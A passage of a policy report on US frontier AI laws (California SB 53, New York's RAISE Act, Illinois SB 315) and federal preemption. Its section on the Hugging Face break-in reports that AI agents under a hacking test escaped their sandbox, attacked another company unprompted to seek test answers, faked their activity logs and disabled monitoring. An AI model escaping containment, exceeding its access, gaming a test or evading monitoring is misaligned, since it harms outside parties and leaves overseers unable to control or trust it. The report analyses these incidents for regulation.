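Americans for Responsible Innovation worried mainly about the consequences if Congress adopted SB 53's approach nationwide. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix an outdated definition, but Congress may take years even when its members agree. A weakness that is tolerable in a state law could therefore last much longer in a federal one. The group wanted any federal law to let an agency change which models and developers are covered and what companies must report. It also wanted federal experts to have legal authority to respond to an imminent catastrophe.

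The negotiations in New York give this worry some support. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and start-ups had been suggesting that the RAISE Act follow SB 53 more closely. They could point to SB 53 as a ready-made alternative that another large Democratic state had already enacted. After Hochul signed the act, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed having similar laws in two large states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that the company still preferred a single federal standard.

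Legally, SB 53 prevents only California's cities and counties from setting stricter rules. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, but that clause concedes nothing, because federal law would prevail anyway. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the act's definitions, it must align them with federal ones as far as the act's purposes allow. A narrow federal definition could therefore influence California's, although the Legislature would still have to approve the change.

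Bores answered the objection when Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act. He told City & State that the negotiators had proved SB 53 was "merely a first step", not the ceiling some in the industry had claimed it was. The RAISE Act's shorter reporting deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and rulemaking power support his claim. But the final act is much closer to SB 53 than to the bill he had passed in June. Illinois's audit requirement is better evidence, because it goes beyond both laws.

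States cannot remove the risk of federal preemption, since Congress could override Illinois's audits along with other state AI rules. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to Cooley. The threat predates SB 53. Senator Ted Cruz had pushed for the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate dropped in July 2025, and the Center for AI Safety noted that September that he had revived the idea. But SB 53 may have made preemption easier to defend, because Congress could copy it, override stronger state rules, and still claim to be regulating AI.

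## The opponents' case against both laws

Industry groups objected both to the details of SB 53 and to states writing such laws at all. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, a technology trade group, explained their objections to the details in a joint letter of September 2025, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed. They relied heavily on the report of Newsom's Working Group, but it supports only some of their points.

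### The trade groups' letter

The trade groups' first complaint, like Newsom's about SB 1047, was that the law applied based on size rather than risk. Under SB 53, if two companies trained identical models, only a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework.

The Working Group largely supported them on this point and, like the letter, cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It also warned that thresholds based on the developer can cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

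But DeepSeek is an awkward example, because it was not among the frontier developers that the Institute for Law & AI could identify in January 2026. Removing the revenue test would therefore probably not have brought DeepSeek under the law. Covering it would have required a lower compute threshold or a test of what a model can do, and neither is proposed in the printed letter. Many advocates would have welcomed wider coverage.

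BSA, which represents business software companies, complained that the July text did not account for how people use a model. The same model might support a hospital or suggest a recipe, it said, and businesses that build on the model differ in how well they can control the risks. Newsom had made much the same objection to SB 1047, and in both cases it fits catastrophic risks poorly.

The letter's point about downstream developers is stronger. Companies often fine-tune other developers' models, or train them further for a particular purpose, which can make the models more dangerous. The trade groups wanted the law to state that a developer has no duties over a model that an unrelated party has substantially modified. SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models" but does not make clear whether an altered copy counts. An extra sentence in the bill could have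 settled this. The developer's exposure is limited, though, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when it discovers the incident.

The trade groups noted that the Working Group had recognised this chain of companies. But Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the original developer's disclosures help the other companies choose their own safety practices, which is a reason to require more of the original developer.

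The letter stretched the report's meaning further on trade secrets and security. It quoted the group's advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those who can fix them, to argue against the confidential summaries of internal risks that companies must send to Cal OES. But that passage is about details that will eventually reach a wider audience, and Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that disclosure to a limited group, such as a government agency, may sometimes be appropriate.

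Someone could steal the summaries from Cal OES, whatever precautions the office takes. The trade groups also objected to having to justify redactions, though a company has to do so only as far as it safely can.

Finally, the trade groups wanted more time to report incidents and correct violations, but cited nothing from the Working Group in support. They argued that a company may not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. SB 53 lets a company amend its report later, and the first report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A grace period for correcting violations makes sense for a missing web page, but it would defeat the purpose of an incident deadline. The complaint about reporting time has more force in New York, where companies have 72 hours.

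### One national rule

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 to argue for harmonised rules. He proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This would have spared companies from proving the same thing several times. It would also have replaced a duty enforceable by California's Attorney General with commitments outside his power to enforce.

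The Working Group gave some support to the general idea, advising lawmakers to harmonise disclosure rules with those elsewhere "where appropriate". SB 53 does this only for incident reports, by letting Cal OES accept equivalent federal rules.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, so the estimate covers far more than rules for the few companies that train frontier models and is not much use for judging SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

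CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave more concrete examples at a conference on 1 December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. He also warned that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and might drive some services out of certain states. Those burdens are real but come from other laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare small businesses almost entirely, which CCIA's own letter had complained about.

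Advocates reply that the California and New York laws nearly match, so they do not form a patchwork. This argument became much stronger after Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act. A developer can write one framework in the detail that New York requires and use it in both states. The two laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, and a company that meets New York's reporting deadline will normally meet California's too. The company still has to deal with two agencies, register and pay fees in New York, and risk lawsuits from two attorneys general. These are modest burdens for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

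The reply works only while the laws match, and Illinois has already added audits. Utah's experience also suggests that similar laws would not satisfy every opponent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that used SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate.

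Fiefia's bill was similar to SB 53 but also required child-protection plans for large chatbots. If inconsistency had been the main problem, the White House could have asked Utah to remove the additions. Calling the bill "unfixable" suggests that the White House objected to any state regulation of frontier models.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) quotes him as saying that either the United States or China would win in AI, and that companies could "forget it" if they needed approvals from 50 states. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to get state approval for a model, though New York requires large developers to register.

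The order required the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the funds in a federal broadband programme that were not used for building networks.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with federal rules for airlines and car emissions, where Congress itself overrode the states. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that her memo gave three possible grounds for a challenge: that a state law is illegal, that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations override it.

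The Justice Department has since backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in two cases. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the department joined the suit (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. This was a partial success for the opponents, but the lawsuit may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024.

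The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. The department filed in support of xAI there too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September, the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm; xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

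Neither case tests a law like SB 53. But in its Colorado complaint, xAI argued that the state's disclosure requirements compelled it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and a company could make the same argument against a duty to publish a safety framework. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on that argument against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it is unclear whether either state has lost any broadband money.

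The Federal Trade Commission took a different approach in July 2026, when it sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever they conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

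### Bills in Congress

Congress could override both laws, and in June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill to do so for three years. It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, federal law would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

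Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a three-year freeze. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said at the December conference, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law. The word "new" might have left existing duties in place, but the bill would have made them hard to strengthen.

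On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The midterm elections strengthened her position by giving Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. The advocates' preferred form of preemption is therefore the leading proposal in the House, though the full text has not appeared and Trump could veto it.

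Some Republicans also oppose federal preemption. In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for federal safety testing and incident reporting that would leave state AI laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, similarly proposed at the December conference that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without weakening those protections.

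### Pressure on the advocates

OpenAI's dispute with Encode grew out of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. In December 2024, Encode supported Musk's request for a court order to stop the plan. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin.

Calvin described the subpoena publicly that October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He said a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home at dinnertime and that it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while SB 53 was still under debate.

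Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding, so it was reasonable to ask who was behind the group. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether its opponent in court was paying Encode. It is much harder to see why it needed an advocate's messages to legislators to find out. A demand like this can take up a small organisation's time and money whatever its purpose, though the timing does not prove that OpenAI meant to affect SB 53.

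The pressure in Albany was more conventional, taking the form of lobbying and of fundraisers for Hochul, which both sides held.

Bores himself became a target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), spent more than $8 million against him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He was the only candidate the group had opposed. Leading the Future's funders include the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its advertisements attacked Bores over his past work for the data company Palantir, and they hardly needed to mention the RAISE Act for other politicians to understand the message.

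In June 2026 Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by about 35% to 39%. The industry's money may have hurt him, but super PACs that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much supporting him. Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, also supported Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, backed him with at least $10 million. According to Transformer, some observers thought the attacks had only raised Bores's profile.

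Leading the Future says it supports a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Lasher is not an obvious ally of the group. He told the AI companies in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

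## Whether disclosure duties change what companies do

Supporters of the narrow laws expected companies to take more care once they had to publish their safety plans and follow them. Critics expected companies to promise little and drop promises that became inconvenient. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, so there is nearly a year of evidence. All of it comes from California, because New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

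Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly privacy committee, which approved SB 53 twice. At a hearing on 10 August 2026 she said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety policy. The rating implied that the model could help cause significant harm through cyberattacks, especially if automated or used at scale. The framework calls for safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

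The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's response that it needed the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said it had not found such autonomy in the model, but that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

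The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI complied if its safety report only explained what the framework had always meant. If the report changed the meaning, OpenAI released the model under a rule it had not yet properly adopted, and had to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days. A court would have to decide which by reading a framework that OpenAI wrote and admits is unclear. The audits in the July 2025 text were meant to catch passages like this, though they would not have started until 2030. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still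 listed how detailed frameworks should be among the choices facing California.

The episode gives supporters some evidence that disclosure duties matter. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published policy with the company's own account of the model, and OpenAI had to answer an accusation of lawbreaking. A year earlier, it would have faced only embarrassment. But the law did not change the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The floor is low because a company can choose its own plan and revise it.

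The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No lawsuit over the release is publicly known, so the legal question is unresolved.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more dangerous. A revised version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

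SB 53 permitted this. The law does not require any company to promise a pause, and a company that has promised one needs nobody's approval to withdraw the promise. It can do so because its rivals have not made the same promise.

When Anthropic dropped the pledge, its duties under SB 53 depended on which document the pledge was in. A company can publish one document as its frontier AI framework under the law and keep a separate voluntary policy that goes further. If the pledge was part of Anthropic's statutory framework, dropping it was a material change, and the company had until 26 March to publish the new text and its reasons. From then on it had to follow the new text. If the pledge was only in a voluntary policy, SB 53 did not require an explanation. Either way, the law barred Anthropic from making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

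Before the revision, between 1 January and 24 February, the Attorney General could have sued a company that broke a pledge in its statutory framework. That gives companies an incentive to remove a promise before it becomes awkward, as some critics had feared. This incentive probably did not drive Anthropic's decision, because the maximum fine of $1 million is trivial beside the cost of pausing development, and competition is enough to explain the change.

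The revision fits badly with Anthropic's argument that SB 53, by creating a common legal duty, would reduce the competitive pressure to cut back on safety work. Less than two months after the duty took effect, Anthropic loosened its own policy with its competitors in mind. Anthropic was right that the pressure exists, but SB 53 could not relieve it in this case, because the common duty is to publish a framework, while the pledge concerned whether to keep building.

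The Future of Life Institute, which signed the SB 53 sponsors' letter in 2025, grades nine leading AI companies twice a year. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute found in its latest index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines.

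Critics predicted this pattern, but it cannot show that SB 53 caused the change, since competition would have pushed companies the same way without a law. Companies' testing and security promises could also have become firmer while the pause pledges disappeared. A line-by-line comparison of each company's policies from before and after January 2026 would be better evidence. Critics would have a strong case if companies had replaced definite promises with vague ones just as the promises became enforceable, and supporters would have one if the companies that had published least now made specific commitments and kept them.

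For now, supporters can say that outsiders noticed and criticised the retreat, but none of the four companies is known to have restored its pledge as a result.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and placed the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack another company, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

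About 700 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to a later complaint by California's Attorney General. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer data sets. KQED reported that the company detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

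SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The September 2025 amendments narrowed the categories for model weights, loss of control and deception, so the result for the break-in differs between the July and September texts. The July wording below comes from the bill as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) received it.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 wording | Did the break-in qualify? | Signed wording | Did the break-in qualify? |
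|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or theft | No sign of it | Only if it results in death or injury | No |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control | Causes death, injury or damage to rights in money or property | Probably | Causes death or injury | No |
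| Deception of the developer | Model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Probably | The same, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Under the July wording, OpenAI would very likely have owed the state a report for loss of control alone. The agents had escaped, Hugging Face had to bear the cost of an intrusion, and the text set no minimum for financial damage. Under the signed law, whether OpenAI owed a report depends entirely on whether there was deception.

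Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, examined each element of the deception clause and doubted that the break-in met them all. They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. In late August METR, a research non-profit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

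The clause also excludes tests, but only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably fell outside the exclusion. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text better supports Arnold and Llerena's reading.

The last requirement is that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, because the incident caused limited financial harm, injured nobody and fell far short of mass casualties. But the clause concerns risk, not just the damage done so far. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which can create a catastrophic risk under SB 53. OpenAI could answer that an attack on a website for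 AI researchers did not suggest a danger to 50 lives or $1 billion in property.

The state read the reporting requirement narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of an ordinary hack, in which criminals break into an AI company, but it is a weaker answer when the company's own models carry out the break-in. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings about the logs.

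A report was therefore arguably due, but Cal OES, which would have received it, thought otherwise. The Attorney General would have had trouble winning a fine from a company that agreed with the agency. OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were responsible, so any 15-day deadline had passed by 5 August. No report to Cal OES is publicly known. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities but did not name them.

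### What a report would have added

Under the stricter July wording, the state would not have learned much, because OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already covered more than the few basic facts a report had to contain. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how hard the test environment had been to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating, how long the company took to notice, or whether similar incidents had happened before.

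METR and another research group, Redwood Research, answered some of these questions in their August report, but on terms that OpenAI set. According to Mission Local, the company limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

The limits matter for SB 53 because a company's framework must cover internal use as well as released models. If OpenAI's staff did not take precautions promised in its framework, the company broke the law even if it did not have to report the break-in. The researchers had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI followed its framework, and no auditor had a right to do so.

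Since July, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. In September Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

The break-in did change OpenAI's conduct. In August the company said that strengthening security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model that it feared might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, until stronger controls were in place. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked California to extend SB 53 to require monitoring during development as well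 as disclosure. Under the proposal described in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

The request may partly serve OpenAI's interests. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect established developers from newer competitors, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. Whatever its motive, OpenAI was asking for a duty to act, and a public failure seems to have influenced it more than almost eight months under a duty to publish.

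A supporter of SB 53 could fairly cite the pause on Astra as an example of a company following its framework. Whether it counts as a success for the law depends on whether staff stopped the work because the framework bound them or because the company had just hacked someone else's systems. Internal records might show the reason, and a lawsuit could uncover them.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

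In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in, and on the 30th he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit rests on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither ground depends on SB 53, but a violation of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice.

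The older laws offer Bonta some advantages. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. But their fines are much smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. If both were liable every time, 200 violations would add up to the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one.

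More importantly, the older laws let Bonta challenge the quality of OpenAI's precautions. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the company's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. That is an argument about reasonable care, which SB 1047 would have required of developers and SB 53 does not. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, a claim closer to SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

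The complaint contains the most damaging evidence so far on disclosure. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. If those figures are right, the state learned of more than 50 undisclosed incidents by investigating. SB 53 had been in force for more than half a year when Bonta began his investigation, and its reporting duty had not made those incidents public.

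The complaint also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents used deception to do this, the July 2025 wording would have required a report, but the signed law would require one only if the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

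These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also described OpenAI's investigation of the break-in as extensive and transparent. SB 53 was supposed to keep companies from leaving the state uninformed, but according to the complaint, the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent.

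### What the public cannot see

SB 53 may have worked better than the public record suggests, because the most useful reports are secret. California's public records law does not cover incident reports or summaries of risk from internal use. A company on the three-month schedule quoted on the Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* would have sent at least three summaries by now.

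OpenAI's summaries could be revealing because they are meant to cover risk from unreleased models, and most of the agents in the July break-in ran on a research model that the company had never released (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). If a summary from the spring described the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May, SB 53 gave the state a warning before the attack, and the question would be why nobody acted on it. If the summary left the activity out, or OpenAI sent none, the critics would be right that confidential disclosure adds little without a way to check it.

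The law's wording may let a company avoid addressing catastrophic risk from internal use. It requires a summary of "any assessment" of that risk but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report only the assessments a company has made gives the company a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

SB 53 also limits what officials can share. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the bill, they may pass on incident reports and employees' disclosures, but the committee does not mention internal-use summaries in that context. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since the federal government would usually lead on a national security threat. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a system that financial regulators already use. Ziosi and colleagues, who support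 the law's general approach, want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, a member of their writing group, has since joined Cal OES.

The first annual reports from Cal OES and the Attorney General are due from 1 January 2027. Both will contain only combined, anonymised information. Because so few companies are covered, officials may have to leave out almost everything that would identify an event.

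Supporters' case would be strongest if Cal OES received reports of deceptive models that the public had not heard about, before anyone was hurt. A count of zero would be harder to interpret, because outsiders could not tell whether nothing had met the definition or companies had failed to report.

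## Whether the narrow laws led to stronger ones

Many supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act valued them mainly as a foundation for stronger laws. In May 2026 Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, wrote that such laws might be a "springboard toward stronger, more mature forms of AI governance", or that their modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm". His statement, quoted in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), was about an Illinois bill that soon became the first state law to make frontier developers hire outside auditors.

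### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act uses the same core template as SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Its definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident follow SB 53 almost word for word. Its 72-hour reporting deadline, registration requirement and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones match New York's.

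The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, two years before the audits that Senator Wiener dropped from SB 53 would have begun. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent in New York's or California's law, although some press coverage credited New York with a one-off audit.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, though the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and make no copies. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The company chooses and pays its own auditor, although neither may have a financial interest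 in the other and payment may not depend on the result.

The auditor required by the Illinois act checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its AI is safe. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that a company could do everything its framework promised and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The audit dropped from SB 53 had the same limit, but its auditor would also have had to point out any passage in a company's protocol so unclear that compliance couldn't be judged. The Illinois act does not require this.

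Illinois also copied one of SB 53's weakest provisions, which requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Ten days after Pritzker signed the act, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Because the break-in injured nobody, the Illinois act would not have required OpenAI to report it as a loss of control either.

### Who supported the Illinois bill, and why

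Of SB 53's three sponsors, only the Secure AI Project appears in the press accounts of the Illinois bill. It testified for the bill and asked for some of the amendments. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had already proposed third-party audits in a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also covered chatbots.

OpenAI and Anthropic began the year supporting different bills. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI testified for SB 3444, which would have given developers a safe harbour from liability. In May, Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer had disavowed the safe harbour in written testimony, saying that some people had mistaken the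 company's silence on it for an endorsement. Both companies then supported SB 315, which AI safety organisations also backed. That bill contained neither the safe harbour nor the liability for serious harm to children.

OpenAI's stated reason for supporting the Illinois bill was consistency. Niedermeyer had told an Illinois Senate committee in April that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI already had to meet the rules in California and New York, so a third similar law added little except the audit. Supporting the bill may also have helped OpenAI recover from the criticism of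 SB 3444.

Anthropic emphasized enforcement more. Its head of state and local government relations said that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models grow more powerful, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

The company had become more willing to accept binding rules. In 2024 it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought nobody yet knew what the standards should be. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency", in an essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). His proposal goes much further than the Illinois audit. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.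 A model that failed to meet high safety standards could not be released, or would have to be withdrawn.

The opposition came from trade groups. Jeremy Kudon, who directs a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, said the audits would burden companies with few or no lawyers, but only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. He also complained that Illinois was breaking a principle that three states would follow "the same framework". TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established standards. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said the bill would not stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

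Legislators responded by setting qualifications for auditors. They also delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the act created no civil liability. The state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had asked for changes, but it is not clear who wanted the delay. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0.

### California's laws on auditors

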